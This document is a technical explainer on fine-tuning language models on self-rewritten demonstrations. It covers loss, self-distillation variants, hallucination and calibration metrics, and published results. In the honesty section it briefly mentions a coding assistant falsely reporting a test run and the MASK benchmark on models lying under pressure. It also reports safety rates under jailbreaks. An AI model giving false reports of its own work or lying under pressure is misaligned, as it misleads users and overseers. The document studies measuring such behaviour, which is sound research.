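# Rewriting human demonstrations in a model's own words before fine-tuning

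## Fine-tuning on demonstrations, and how hallucination, calibration and honesty are measured

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. To turn one into a useful assistant, developers usually train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. People write many of these answers. A developer can also show the model a human answer, have it write its own version, and train it on that version instead. The question is whether a model trained this way learns something different from one trained on the human answers, and in particular whether it invents fewer facts, has confidence that more closely matches its accuracy, and reports on itself more honestly.

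Training on a faithful paraphrase can have a different effect from training on the original, even though the two have the same meaning. Training acts on the probabilities of particular words, and a model can assign very different probabilities to two sentences that mean the same thing.

### What fine-tuning changes

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and most of what it can recall about the world comes from there. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and uses far less text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

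p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and everything before it in the answer. The SFT loss for a human answer h is minus the logarithm of that product:

SFT loss = −log p(h | x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower this loss, which makes the human answer more probable. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds its own term. That term is close to zero when the model assigned the token a high probability, and it grows as the probability falls.

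In an invented example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a person has answered "Canberra, naturally", which is three tokens if the comma counts as one. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, the comma 0.1 and "naturally" 0.1. The product is 0.004, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.92 + 2.30 + 2.30 = 5.52. The model's own wording would be "It is Canberra", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The product is 0.32 and the loss is 1.14. Both answers name the same city, but five sixths of the loss on the human version comes from the comma and "naturally", so most of the pressure to change the model comes from the person's phrasing.

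Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so unlike the total loss, it does not grow with the length of the answer. Here it is e^(5.52/3) = 6.3 for the human answer and e^(1.14/3) = 1.5 for the model's own. A perplexity of 6.3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking among about six equally likely tokens. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training text's perplexity under the model before fine-tuning to gauge how close the text is to what that model would write.

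### On-policy text, off-policy text and the rewrite in between

A language model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is its rule for choosing the next token. On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained, given only the prompt it will see in use. Off-policy text comes from anywhere else, such as a person or another model. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) count even answers from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, because training has changed the model since. They also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which means only that the training dataset is fixed.

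Human demonstrations are off-policy. An answer that the model writes without seeing the human one is on-policy until the model changes. Self-rewriting is harder to classify. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model sees the human answer h while writing its own version r, so r is a sample from p(r | x, h). The training loss is −log p(r | x), which doesn't condition on h. The model therefore wrote the text with the help of a reference, called privileged context, that it won't have when a user asks the question.

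By the strict definition, then, a self-rewritten answer is off-policy. How far off varies, and an identity that Zhang and colleagues use makes the distance visible:

p(r | x, h) = p(r | x) × [ p(r | x, h) / p(r | x) ]

The ratio in brackets shows how many times more likely the model was to write this text after seeing the reference. If it is close to 1, the model would have been about as likely to write the text without the reference, so the rewrite is effectively on-policy. If it is in the thousands, the text came mostly from the reference. The same paraphrase can contain both kinds of token, such as an ordinary opening phrase followed by a name that the model could only have copied.

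*Mind the Gap* (2025) labels its training data according to this gradation. It reserves "on-policy data" for correct answers that the model reached unaided and uses "rewritten data" for paraphrases written with access to the expert solution. The expert's own text is kept as a fallback.

### Three methods called self-distillation

Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the teacher is the same model or a copy of it. Three quite different procedures share the name, and two of them need a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over tokens a drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes the token than Q does:

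KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

It is zero when the two agree, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

In self-rewriting, the teacher is the model with the reference in its context. The student receives only the teacher's finished text and is trained on it with the ordinary SFT loss.

On-policy self-distillation produces no rewritten answer. In the method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the student first answers the prompt alone. The teacher, the same model but with a demonstration d added to its prompt, then gives its own probabilities for each next token along the student's answer, mistakes included. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

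KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x, d) )

where q stands for the teacher. Its parameters are usually a slowly updated average of the student's. That is the order of P and Q in the derivation; in practice Shenfeld and colleagues put the teacher first, because it worked better. Either way, the demonstration influences training only through the teacher's opinion of what the student wrote.

Snapshot regularization leaves the original demonstration in place as the target. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

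loss = SFT loss + λ × KL( frozen copy ‖ current model )

The frozen copy is the model from an earlier point in training, and it gets no privileged context. The penalty averages over token positions, and λ sets its weight. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the term amounts to KL regularization and keep the older name for continuity with research on continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. Under this method the model in the earlier example still trains on "Canberra, naturally", but it is penalized if its predictions drift from the frozen copy's.

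Yang and colleagues (2024) used the name Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) for self-rewriting, and Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used it for on-policy self-distillation. In Song and Zheng and in Zhang and colleagues, "SDFT" means the 2026 method. A result credited to "SDFT" with no author or year could belong to either method.

### Counting hallucinations

A hallucination is a false or unsupported factual statement that a model presents as true. Long answers usually mix supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is uninformative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen knowledge source. The paper tests this method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. If Wikipedia supports four of an answer's six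 atomic facts, the answer scores 66.7%. A model's FActScore is the average of these percentages over all the prompts it answers. A true detail can count against the model if the source omits it.

Min and colleagues (2023) leave refusals out of the average when they calculate FActScore. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a score that counts a refusal as fully supported. Suppose a model refuses four of ten prompts and gets half its claims right in each of the other six. Its FActScore is 50% by the 2023 rule and (4 × 100 + 6 × 50) / 10 = 70% by the 2026 rule. Neither rule is wrong, since a refusal does avoid a fabrication, but scores from the two can't be compared directly.

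Becker and colleagues also report the share of supported claims among non-refusals, which is the safer measure of how reliable the model is when it answers. This share pools the claims from all answers, so long answers count more than short ones. If one answer has 1 supported claim out of 2 and another has 27 out of 30, the average of the two percentages is 70%, while the pooled share is 28 out of 32, or 87.5%.

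All these figures measure precision, so they don't penalise a model for leaving things out. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or writing fewer facts. Reporting the number of supported claims alongside the percentage helps readers tell whether a high score reflects knowledge or omission.

Some studies define hallucination more narrowly. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. This definition isolates damage from training, which suits their purpose, but it would exclude an invented biography of someone the model never had any information about.

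### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Their main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

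ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / n) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which are grouped into two bins by confidence. In the upper bin, its confidence averages 0.9 over 60 questions and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. In the lower bin, its confidence averages 0.6 over 40 questions and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model knows the answers, since a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

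Guo and colleagues worked with classifiers, which pick one label from a list and give it a probability. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. The model in the Australian example gives "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.32, partly because "Canberra" alone is another good answer. It could put nearly all its probability on answers that name Canberra and still give any one wording a low probability. Researchers who study calibration in language models therefore have to specify whether they measure confidence by the probability of certain tokens, a number that the model states, or how often repeated samples agree.

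### Truthful and honest

People often use these two words as synonyms, but *Truthful AI* separates them. In *Truthful AI* (2021), a system is truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. In logical form:

truthful: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ true(S)

honest: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

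undeluded: for every statement S, believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, but otherwise a system can be honest or truthful without being both. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. If it says "Canberra" only because the user seems to want that answer, it is being dishonest even though the answer is true.

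Measuring honesty requires some evidence of what a model believes, though it is disputed whether "belief" is the right word for a language model. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They first put the model in a setting that rewards a falsehood about some fact, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. They count a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts the belief shown in the neutral answers. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Ren and colleagues argue that many tests presented as honesty tests measure only accuracy, so a model can look more honest just by knowing more. The MASK score does not count dodging a question as lying, which causes a problem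 similar to the one refusals cause for FActScore.

Honesty also covers what a model says about itself. For example, a coding assistant might report a successful test run when it ran no tests. Detecting this requires a record of what the assistant did, because a general reference such as an encyclopedia can't show whether the tests ran.

### What a rewrite can change

Becker and colleagues point out that a factual demonstration teaches a model both how to answer and which claims to make. A rewrite can change the wording (phrasing, order, length and tone) or the factual content (the claims the answer makes). For fine-tuning, the claims that matter are those the model must supply from memory, not those already in the prompt. Some of the knowledge needed is implicit, such as the three lines and syllable counts a model must know to write a haiku.

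"Canberra, naturally" and "It is Canberra" differ only in wording. But a prompt might ask for the birthplace of an obscure bridge engineer, and the human answer might name a village that the model cannot recall. If the model gives the village's name a probability of 0.001 from the prompt alone, that one token adds 6.9 to the loss, more than the whole of "Canberra, naturally". While rewriting, the model has the human answer in its context and can copy the name with a probability near 1. The paraphrase will read naturally and most of its tokens will be easy to predict, but it will still contain the village's name, which the model must learn to produce without seeing the human answer.

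A claim is known if the model can reliably recall it before fine-tuning, by some stated test. The village is an unknown claim. A known claim can still be false, because a model can reliably recall a popular error. Training on unknown claims is a suspected cause of later fabrication, and a faithful paraphrase keeps all of them. To avoid training the model to state the village, the rewriter has to drop it, say that the birthplace is uncertain, or decline to answer. A rewriter can also change the content unintentionally, by adding a detail that the human answer never contained.

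## How a demonstration is rewritten, and what rewriting did in tests

Yang and colleagues introduced self-rewriting in 2024 as a way to teach a chat model a new skill without damaging the skills it already had. Later papers mostly share that aim and test rewriting on mathematics, so they rarely measure hallucination. But the details of a rewriting procedure also determine which factual claims end up in the training text. An invented example makes those details easier to follow.

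Suppose the prompt is "Who was Ada Verrin?" and a person has answered "Belgian cellist-composer, b. 1871, pupil of Emil Roskam." Verrin is a minor composer invented for this example. The model can reliably recall her nationality and instrument, but not her birth year or teacher. Given only the prompt and the preceding words, it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the year and 0.001 to the teacher's name. For simplicity, the year and the name count as one token each.

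### The 2024 procedure

For most tasks, Yang and colleagues used a template that contains the original instruction, the human answer labelled "Reference Answer", and the directive "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." Given the prompt x and the human answer h, the model then samples a rewrite r. The template for maths problems differs slightly and ends by encouraging the model to think step by step, so that the rewrite starts with reasoning.

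Next comes a check. For a maths problem, a program extracts the final result from the rewrite and compares it with the result in the human answer. The training target t is

t = r if the two results match, and t = h if they don't

and the loss is −log p(t | x). The new dataset therefore has as many examples as the old one, some in the model's wording and some still in the original wording. Yang and colleagues didn't report how many fell into each group. They describe the check only as a set of simple heuristics, with the maths comparison as their example. An answer about a composer has no final result to extract.

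A model given the Verrin demonstration would probably write something like "Ada Verrin was a Belgian composer and cellist. She was born in 1871 and studied with Emil Roskam." This faithful paraphrase keeps all four claims. The model can copy the year and the teacher's name while rewriting, but in training it has to produce them from the prompt alone, as with the bridge engineer's birthplace.

Paraphrasing does little to reduce the loss on the unknown claims. The year adds −log 0.01 = 4.6 and the name adds −log 0.001 = 6.9, for a total of 11.5, and rewording the sentence around them needn't change that. If the rest of the human answer adds 12 and the rest of the paraphrase adds only 3, the total loss falls from 23.5 to 14.5, and the unknown claims' share of it rises from 49% to 79%. Rewriting has removed most of the pressure to imitate the person's clipped style, but the model is still trained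 just as strongly to state facts it doesn't know.

### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned one copy on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, keeping nearly all other settings the same. For both copies they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The three skills were tool use (writing a correct function call), grade-school maths and writing code. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

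| Training data | Tool use | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool use, original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Tool use, rewritten answers | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Maths, original answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Maths, rewritten answers | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Code, original answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Code, rewritten answers | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

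The rewritten answers taught the target skill about as well as the originals and usually harmed the other two skills less. They did not prevent all the harm, and training on rewritten code still cut the tool-use score from 19.6 to 8.0. Some of the gaps are also small in absolute terms. The code test, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the difference between 9.8 and 15.2 is nine problems.

Safety and general helpfulness changed more. Yang and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful requests and used keyword matching to judge whether its responses were safe. They then repeated the test with adversarial text appended to each request, a simple form of jailbreak. The original model responded safely to 99.8% of the plain requests and 88.9% of the jailbreaks. Training on the original maths answers lowered these figures to 82.1% and 54.8%, while training on rewritten answers lowered them to 87.1%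 and 65.6%. The gap was widest for Dolly, a general instruction dataset, where the model responded safely to 26.5% of jailbreaks after training on the original answers and 72.7% after training on the rewrites.

Yang and colleagues measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The chat model won 66.0% of comparisons before fine-tuning, 23.4% after training on the original maths answers, and 66.7% after training on the rewritten ones. The few thousand original answers probably taught the model to answer everything as tersely as a maths answer key, which GPT-4 rated poorly, rather than making it that much less capable. Training on original answers doesn't always lower the win rate. When the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on tool use, the original answers raised its win rate from 75.3% to 79.8%, and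 the rewritten ones raised it to 82.2%.

Other models wrote some of the "original" answers in these tests. Text-davinci-003 generated the Alpaca dataset, and GPT-4 generated most of OpenHermes. Rewriting still helped on these datasets, so its benefit doesn't depend on a human having written the original. With Alpaca, for example, the safe rate under jailbreaks was 52.7% with the original answers and 86.2% with rewrites.

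Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples from none to all. As the share rose, the maths, safety and helpfulness scores improved, the model's parameters moved less from their starting values, and its outputs stayed closer to those of the original model. This gradual change is better evidence that the wording itself matters than a single before-and-after comparison would be (the next section covers why wording would matter). However, they measured the similarity of outputs on the same harmful requests they used for the safety score. A model that keeps refusing in its old words scores well on both measures, so the safety and similarity trends are not independent.

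These tests provide little evidence about hallucination. Yang and colleagues ran five knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The scores barely moved with either kind of training text. After training on tool use, for example, they stayed within about a point of the original model's, so there was no loss for rewriting to prevent. The benchmarks also score how a model rates answers supplied to it, whereas fabrication happens when a model has to fill in the details itself, so a model could keep its TruthfulQA score and still start making up details such as the name of an obscure composer's teacher.

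### Attempting the question first

The 2024 procedure shows the model the reference for every example, including those it could have answered alone. *Mind the Gap* uses the reference only when it has to:

1. The model answers the prompt ten times without help. If any attempt reaches the correct result, one correct attempt, chosen at random, becomes the training text.
2. If all ten fail, the model sees the expert solution, with instructions to learn from it and then solve the problem in its own way instead of copying. It again gets ten attempts, and one correct attempt becomes the training text.
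3. If those fail too, the expert solution goes into the dataset unchanged.

The procedure sorted about 48,000 maths problems as follows.

| Model | Solved unaided | Solved with the reference | Left in the expert's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28,752 (59.9%) | 11,620 (24.2%) | 7,634 (15.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26,947 (56.1%) | 16,335 (34.0%) | 4,719 (9.8%) |

The last column makes rewriting look more reliable than it was, because most problems never reached the rewriting stage. Among those that did, Qwen failed to produce an acceptable version for 40% and Llama for 22%, even though both were given ten attempts and a full solution. *Mind the Gap* attributes Qwen's higher failure rate to weaker instruction-following, since this Qwen model had no explicit instruction tuning.

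Training on the mixture worked better than training on the expert solutions alone. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, Qwen's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 23.2% with the expert solutions and to 30.3% with the mixture. Llama's accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.4% with the expert solutions, even though they were correct, and rose to 19.1% with the mixture.

Rewriting helped less when the loss function already gave improbable tokens less weight. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) does this by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. With DFT, switching from expert text to the mixture added 5.4 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, compared with 7.1 and 7.8 under the ordinary loss. Rewriting and reweighting seem to address partly the same problem.

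More than half of the mixture consists of answers that the model wrote unaided, so the improvement can't all come from rewriting. For Qwen with DFT, replacing only the demonstrations for problems Qwen could solve unaided raised average accuracy from 36.6% to 38.8%. Replacing only those for problems it could solve with the reference raised accuracy to 38.4%, and replacing both sets raised it to 42.0%.

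The answers written with the reference were also much less in the model's own words than the unaided ones. For problems that Qwen solved alone, the average log-probability of the training answer rose from −184 for the expert's version to −83 for Qwen's. For problems that it solved with the reference, the average rose only from −281 to −259. Llama showed the same pattern, with a rise from −193 to −128 on problems solved alone and from −342 to −303 on those solved with the reference. From their size, these figures appear to be totals over whole answers, so they depend on length as well as wording. Even so, most of the improbability of the expert's solutions remained after the model rewrote them.

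Unlike the answer to a maths problem, Ada Verrin's birth year can't be worked out by reasoning. Suppose an automatic grader accepts an answer only if it contains all four claims. If the model's guesses at the year and the teacher are independent, it gets both right once in 100,000 attempts, so ten unaided attempts almost certainly fail. When the model can see the reference, it copies both and passes. It is shown the reference because it lacks the facts, and the resulting text trains it to state them.

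A less strict grader, one that checks only nationality and instrument, can pass an unaided answer that gives Verrin the wrong birth year and an invented teacher. The training set would then contain the model's fabrications in place of a true human answer.

### Training a model to rewrite

A rewrite can be probable when the reference is in view and improbable without it, and only the second probability matters in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, therefore train the rewriter itself. Their rewriter is a frozen copy of the model with a LoRA adapter attached. For each demonstration it writes ten candidates, which receive a reward:

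reward = c + c × (λ₁ × fit + λ₂ × variety)

The consistency term c is 1 if a candidate passes two checks and 0 otherwise. A rule first compares the final answer with the reference. If the answer matches, another language model (DeepSeek-V3.2) judges whether the reasoning is valid. A candidate that fails either check gets no reward. Fit is based on the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to the candidate given only the question. It is measured relative to the other candidates that passed. Variety is higher for a candidate that adds a different meaning to the group. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fit and variety count.

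Reinforcement learning then makes the rewriter more likely to produce high-reward candidates. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each candidate's reward with the rewards of the others written for the same demonstration. After training, the rewriter produces one version of every demonstration, and the original answer replaces any version that fails the consistency check.

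Wang and colleagues compared the trained rewriter with their own implementations of the two earlier procedures on 50,000 maths problems. The general score is the average score on three broad exam benchmarks with the maths removed.

| Training text | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, maths | Mistral-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
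| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Rewrites from a fixed prompt (the 2024 procedure) | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| Unaided answers first, then rewrites | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Rewrites from the trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Here fixed-prompt rewriting prevented over a third of the drop in Llama's general score but lost about two thirds of the gain in maths. Yang and colleagues had found little or no such loss on Llama 2. With the trained rewriter, Llama kept most of its maths gain and lost only 2 points on the general score. Mistral scored higher on both measures when fine-tuned on the trained rewriter's solutions than on the original ones.

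Rewarding fit seems to protect the general score. Without that part of the reward, Llama's general average fell to 39.4, slightly below what a fixed prompt achieved. Training the rewriter takes extra computation, about 38 GPU-hours for Llama, compared with 6 for the fine-tuning that followed. But Wang and colleagues found that a rewriter trained on maths could be reused in logic and medicine for the same underlying model.

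The trained rewriter's outputs passed the consistency check for 60% of examples on Llama-3.2-1B, 75% on Llama-3.2-3B and 77% on Mistral. The remaining 23% to 40% of examples kept their original wording, compared with 31% to 47% under fixed-prompt rewriting. Both ranges are well above the shares left unchanged in *Mind the Gap*, which used a larger Llama model and allowed ten attempts at each stage.

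The medical test comes closest to testing factual knowledge. It used questions from medical licensing exams, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 50.2% correctly before fine-tuning. Training on the original answers raised this to 64.8% but lowered the general score from 45.2 to 35.6. Training on fixed-prompt rewrites gave 58.5% and 38.4, and training on those from a rewriter trained on medical data gave 64.0% and 44.7. A good rewrite can evidently preserve most of the benefit of medical training, but exam accuracy doesn't show what a model does when asked for a fact it doesn't know.

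A rewriter can also improve the fit reward by adding predictable filler, because the reward averages over tokens. This matters for Verrin. If the faithful paraphrase has 20 tokens and a total loss of 14.5, its average loss is 0.73. Adding 20 easy tokens with a total loss of 1 lowers the average to 0.39, although the year and the teacher are as improbable as before. One published example suggests that something like this may happen. For a problem about base-8 numbers, the average loss was 0.74 for the original solution, 0.63 for a fixed-prompt rewrite and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. The trained rewriter's version is the longest of the three and begins by restating the question, although Wang and colleagues say it keeps only the essential steps.

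Dropping the year and the teacher would also improve the fit, so a rewriter might learn to do this unless the consistency check counted omissions as errors.

### Mixing two predictions at every token

Hinted Decoding, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, doesn't train a rewriter. Instead, it combines two predictions from the same model while the text is being written. One prediction, q, comes from the model with the reference answer in view, and the other, p, from the model with the question alone. For each next token,

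log (mixed probability) = (1 − w) × log q + w × log p + a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight w is β times the entropy of q, capped at 1. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and it is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. If the reference makes the next token obvious, w is small and the text follows the reference. If many tokens would do, as with connecting words, w is larger and the model's unaided style takes over. The setting β controls how far the balance tips towards that style.

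This rule copies unknown facts very reliably. Suppose the text has reached "She was born in". With the human answer in view, the model gives 1871 a probability of 0.98 and 1880 a probability of 0.001. Without it, the model slightly prefers 1880, at 0.02 against 0.01. If w is 0.1, the mixture makes 1871 about 460 times as probable as 1880:

(0.98 / 0.001)^0.9 × (0.01 / 0.02)^0.1 ≈ 460

The method was designed to do this with the decisive step of a proof. For a birth year, it means the reference has the most control where the model doesn't know the answer.

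Zhang, Liu and colleagues apply the method only to questions that the model gets wrong on its first attempt, and they keep correct first attempts unchanged. They also guard against faulty reasoning that ends in a correct answer copied from the reference. Once the text reaches the marker that introduces the final answer, they stop using the reference-aware prediction and the model finishes on its own. Faulty reasoning should then lead to a wrong answer, which a checker can detect. They discard such cases instead of returning to the original solution.

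The closest figures to a failure rate come from a small test on questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed eight times in a row. With β at 0, which is ordinary rewriting with the reference in view, every final answer was correct. The share of correct answers fell to 70.8% at a β of 5 and 54.2% at 10. The text statistically resembled what the model writes unaided only at 10, where nearly half of the final answers were wrong. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/24, so there may have been as few as 24 questions.

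The training results are harder to interpret because the paper reports inconsistent figures. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% on competition maths before training and 30.1% after training on the original solutions, which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. It scored 35.1% with ordinary rewriting and 36.6% with Hinted Decoding. But a detailed table in the appendix shows the same model rising from 33.6% to only 34.1% with Hinted Decoding, so the gain could be about three points or half a point.

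The two published abstracts also differ. In the March 2026 preprint, *Towards On-Policy SFT* reports that its overall framework, which adds a modified loss function, surpasses offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from a fixed set of the model's earlier answers. In the abstract listed by the machine learning conference ICML, the framework's performance is only "on par" with those methods, which fits the appendix figures better.

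### How rewrites go wrong

Sometimes the model barely changes the demonstration. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the task is to label eight places as countries, states or cities. The rewrite adds a new opening, "I classify the following as", and then repeats the human list line by line. Short factual answers leave little room for rewording. Training on a near-copy does no more harm than training on the original answer, but it lacks the benefit of the model's own phrasing.

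A rewrite fails more seriously when it changes or adds facts. Another published example explains how to extract part of a list in Python. The rewritten answer wrongly says that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list and that `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5. In fact, `a[-2]` returns a single element, and `a[1:3:2]` returns only the one at position 1. There was no final result to compare, so a check like the one used for maths couldn't have caught these errors.

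Chat models tend to elaborate, which gives them more chances to make such mistakes. In a third example, a one-sentence answer naming three types of machine learning became three explanatory paragraphs. The model supplied every added statement from memory. A rewriter that expanded the Verrin answer in the same way might credit her with chamber works or a conservatory post that no source mentions. Elaboration can also break an instruction. One prompt asked for a function call as a single string, but the rewrite added a section explaining the call.

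In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that unchecked rewriting can drift from the original meaning, so they add a filter. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the embeddings of the original and the rewrite aren't similar enough, they keep the original. This should catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it is less suited to catching a single wrong detail, because "born in 1817" and "born in 1871" are nearly identical. Comparing the two texts claim by claim would be a more direct test. Wang and colleagues use a language model to judge the contents of the answer, but they acknowledge that they haven't checked its verdicts on reasoning against human ones.

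A rewrite can also reveal that the model had a reference. One of the maths examples from Yang and colleagues opens with "Here is the response:", which answers the request for a rewrite rather than the maths question. That is only clumsy, but "According to the reference answer, Verrin was born in 1871" would be worse, because a model trained on it might cite a reference to users who never supplied one. Wang and colleagues instruct the model not to mention that it is rewriting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues have the model first write an analysis of the reference, where it can discuss "the provided answer". They then leave that analysis out of the training text.

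Finally, every procedure that falls back on the original answer when rewriting fails leaves the hardest examples in someone else's words. In *Mind the Gap*, the expert solutions left unchanged were also the furthest from Qwen's own style, with an average log-probability of −296 under the model, compared with −184 for the expert solutions to problems that Qwen could solve alone.

How much this matters is less clear. For Llama-3.2-3B, Wang and colleagues tried deleting the quarter of examples whose rewrites failed instead of restoring the original solutions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, was 58.8% with those examples deleted and 58.5% with the originals restored, and the other general benchmarks changed even less. Deleting the examples lowered the average maths score by about 0.8 points. In that experiment, the originals taught the model some maths and caused little or no additional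 forgetting.

A hard maths problem often fails the check because the model can't reconstruct a valid solution even with one in front of it. A hard factual answer can pass easily because the model can copy facts without understanding them. In the Verrin answer, it can copy the date 1871 and the name Roskam, though it couldn't have supplied either itself. Comparing the rewrite with the human answer doesn't show which facts the model copied and which it could already produce. Keeping 1871 and Roskam out of the training text requires a separate test of which facts the model can produce without seeing the human answer, and a rewriter that deletes the others.

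## Why a model changes less when trained on text it would have written

In most of the tests described so far, models trained on rewritten answers kept more of their other abilities than models trained on the originals. This is partly because the SFT loss produces the largest gradients on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and rewritten answers contain fewer of them. Experiments show that the effect also depends on when the model wrote the text and on whether training targets a single text or a range of acceptable continuations.

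### How hard each token pushes

To predict the next token, a model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

If the next token in the training text is k, the loss at that position is

L = −log p_k = −z_k + log Σᵤ exp(z_u)

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each logit, and training moves each logit against its slope. The slope of the first term is −1 for token k and 0 for every other token. The slope of the second term is exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u), which is p_v again. Adding them gives

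∂L/∂z_v = p_v − y_v

where y_v is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others. Researchers call y a one-hot target.

If the model gave the token in the text a probability of 0.9, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.1, and the slopes for all the other logits add up to 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, these figures are −0.99 and 0.99, almost ten times as large.

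The push cannot exceed 1, but the loss has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 50% more loss than one with a probability of 0.01, but pushes only 1% harder. In the Australian example, the three tokens of "Canberra, naturally" push with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, a total of 2.4, while those of "It is Canberra" push with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, a total of 0.9. The human wording therefore pushes 2.7 times as hard, although its loss is 4.8 times as large.

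These pushes act on logits, and their effect on the parameters depends on how each parameter influences each logit. Common optimizers such as Adam also divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so halving every push in a dataset wouldn't halve the change to the model.

Pushes from a model's own text also tend to cancel out. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Of 100 fresh samples, about 90 contain A, and each pushes A's logit up with a strength of 0.1. The other ten contain B, and each pushes A's logit down with a strength of 0.9. The upward and downward pushes each total 9, so on average the logit doesn't change. A model therefore can't learn anything from unfiltered samples of its own text, except by chance. The developer has to select among the samples, for example by keeping only correct answers, or add outside information.

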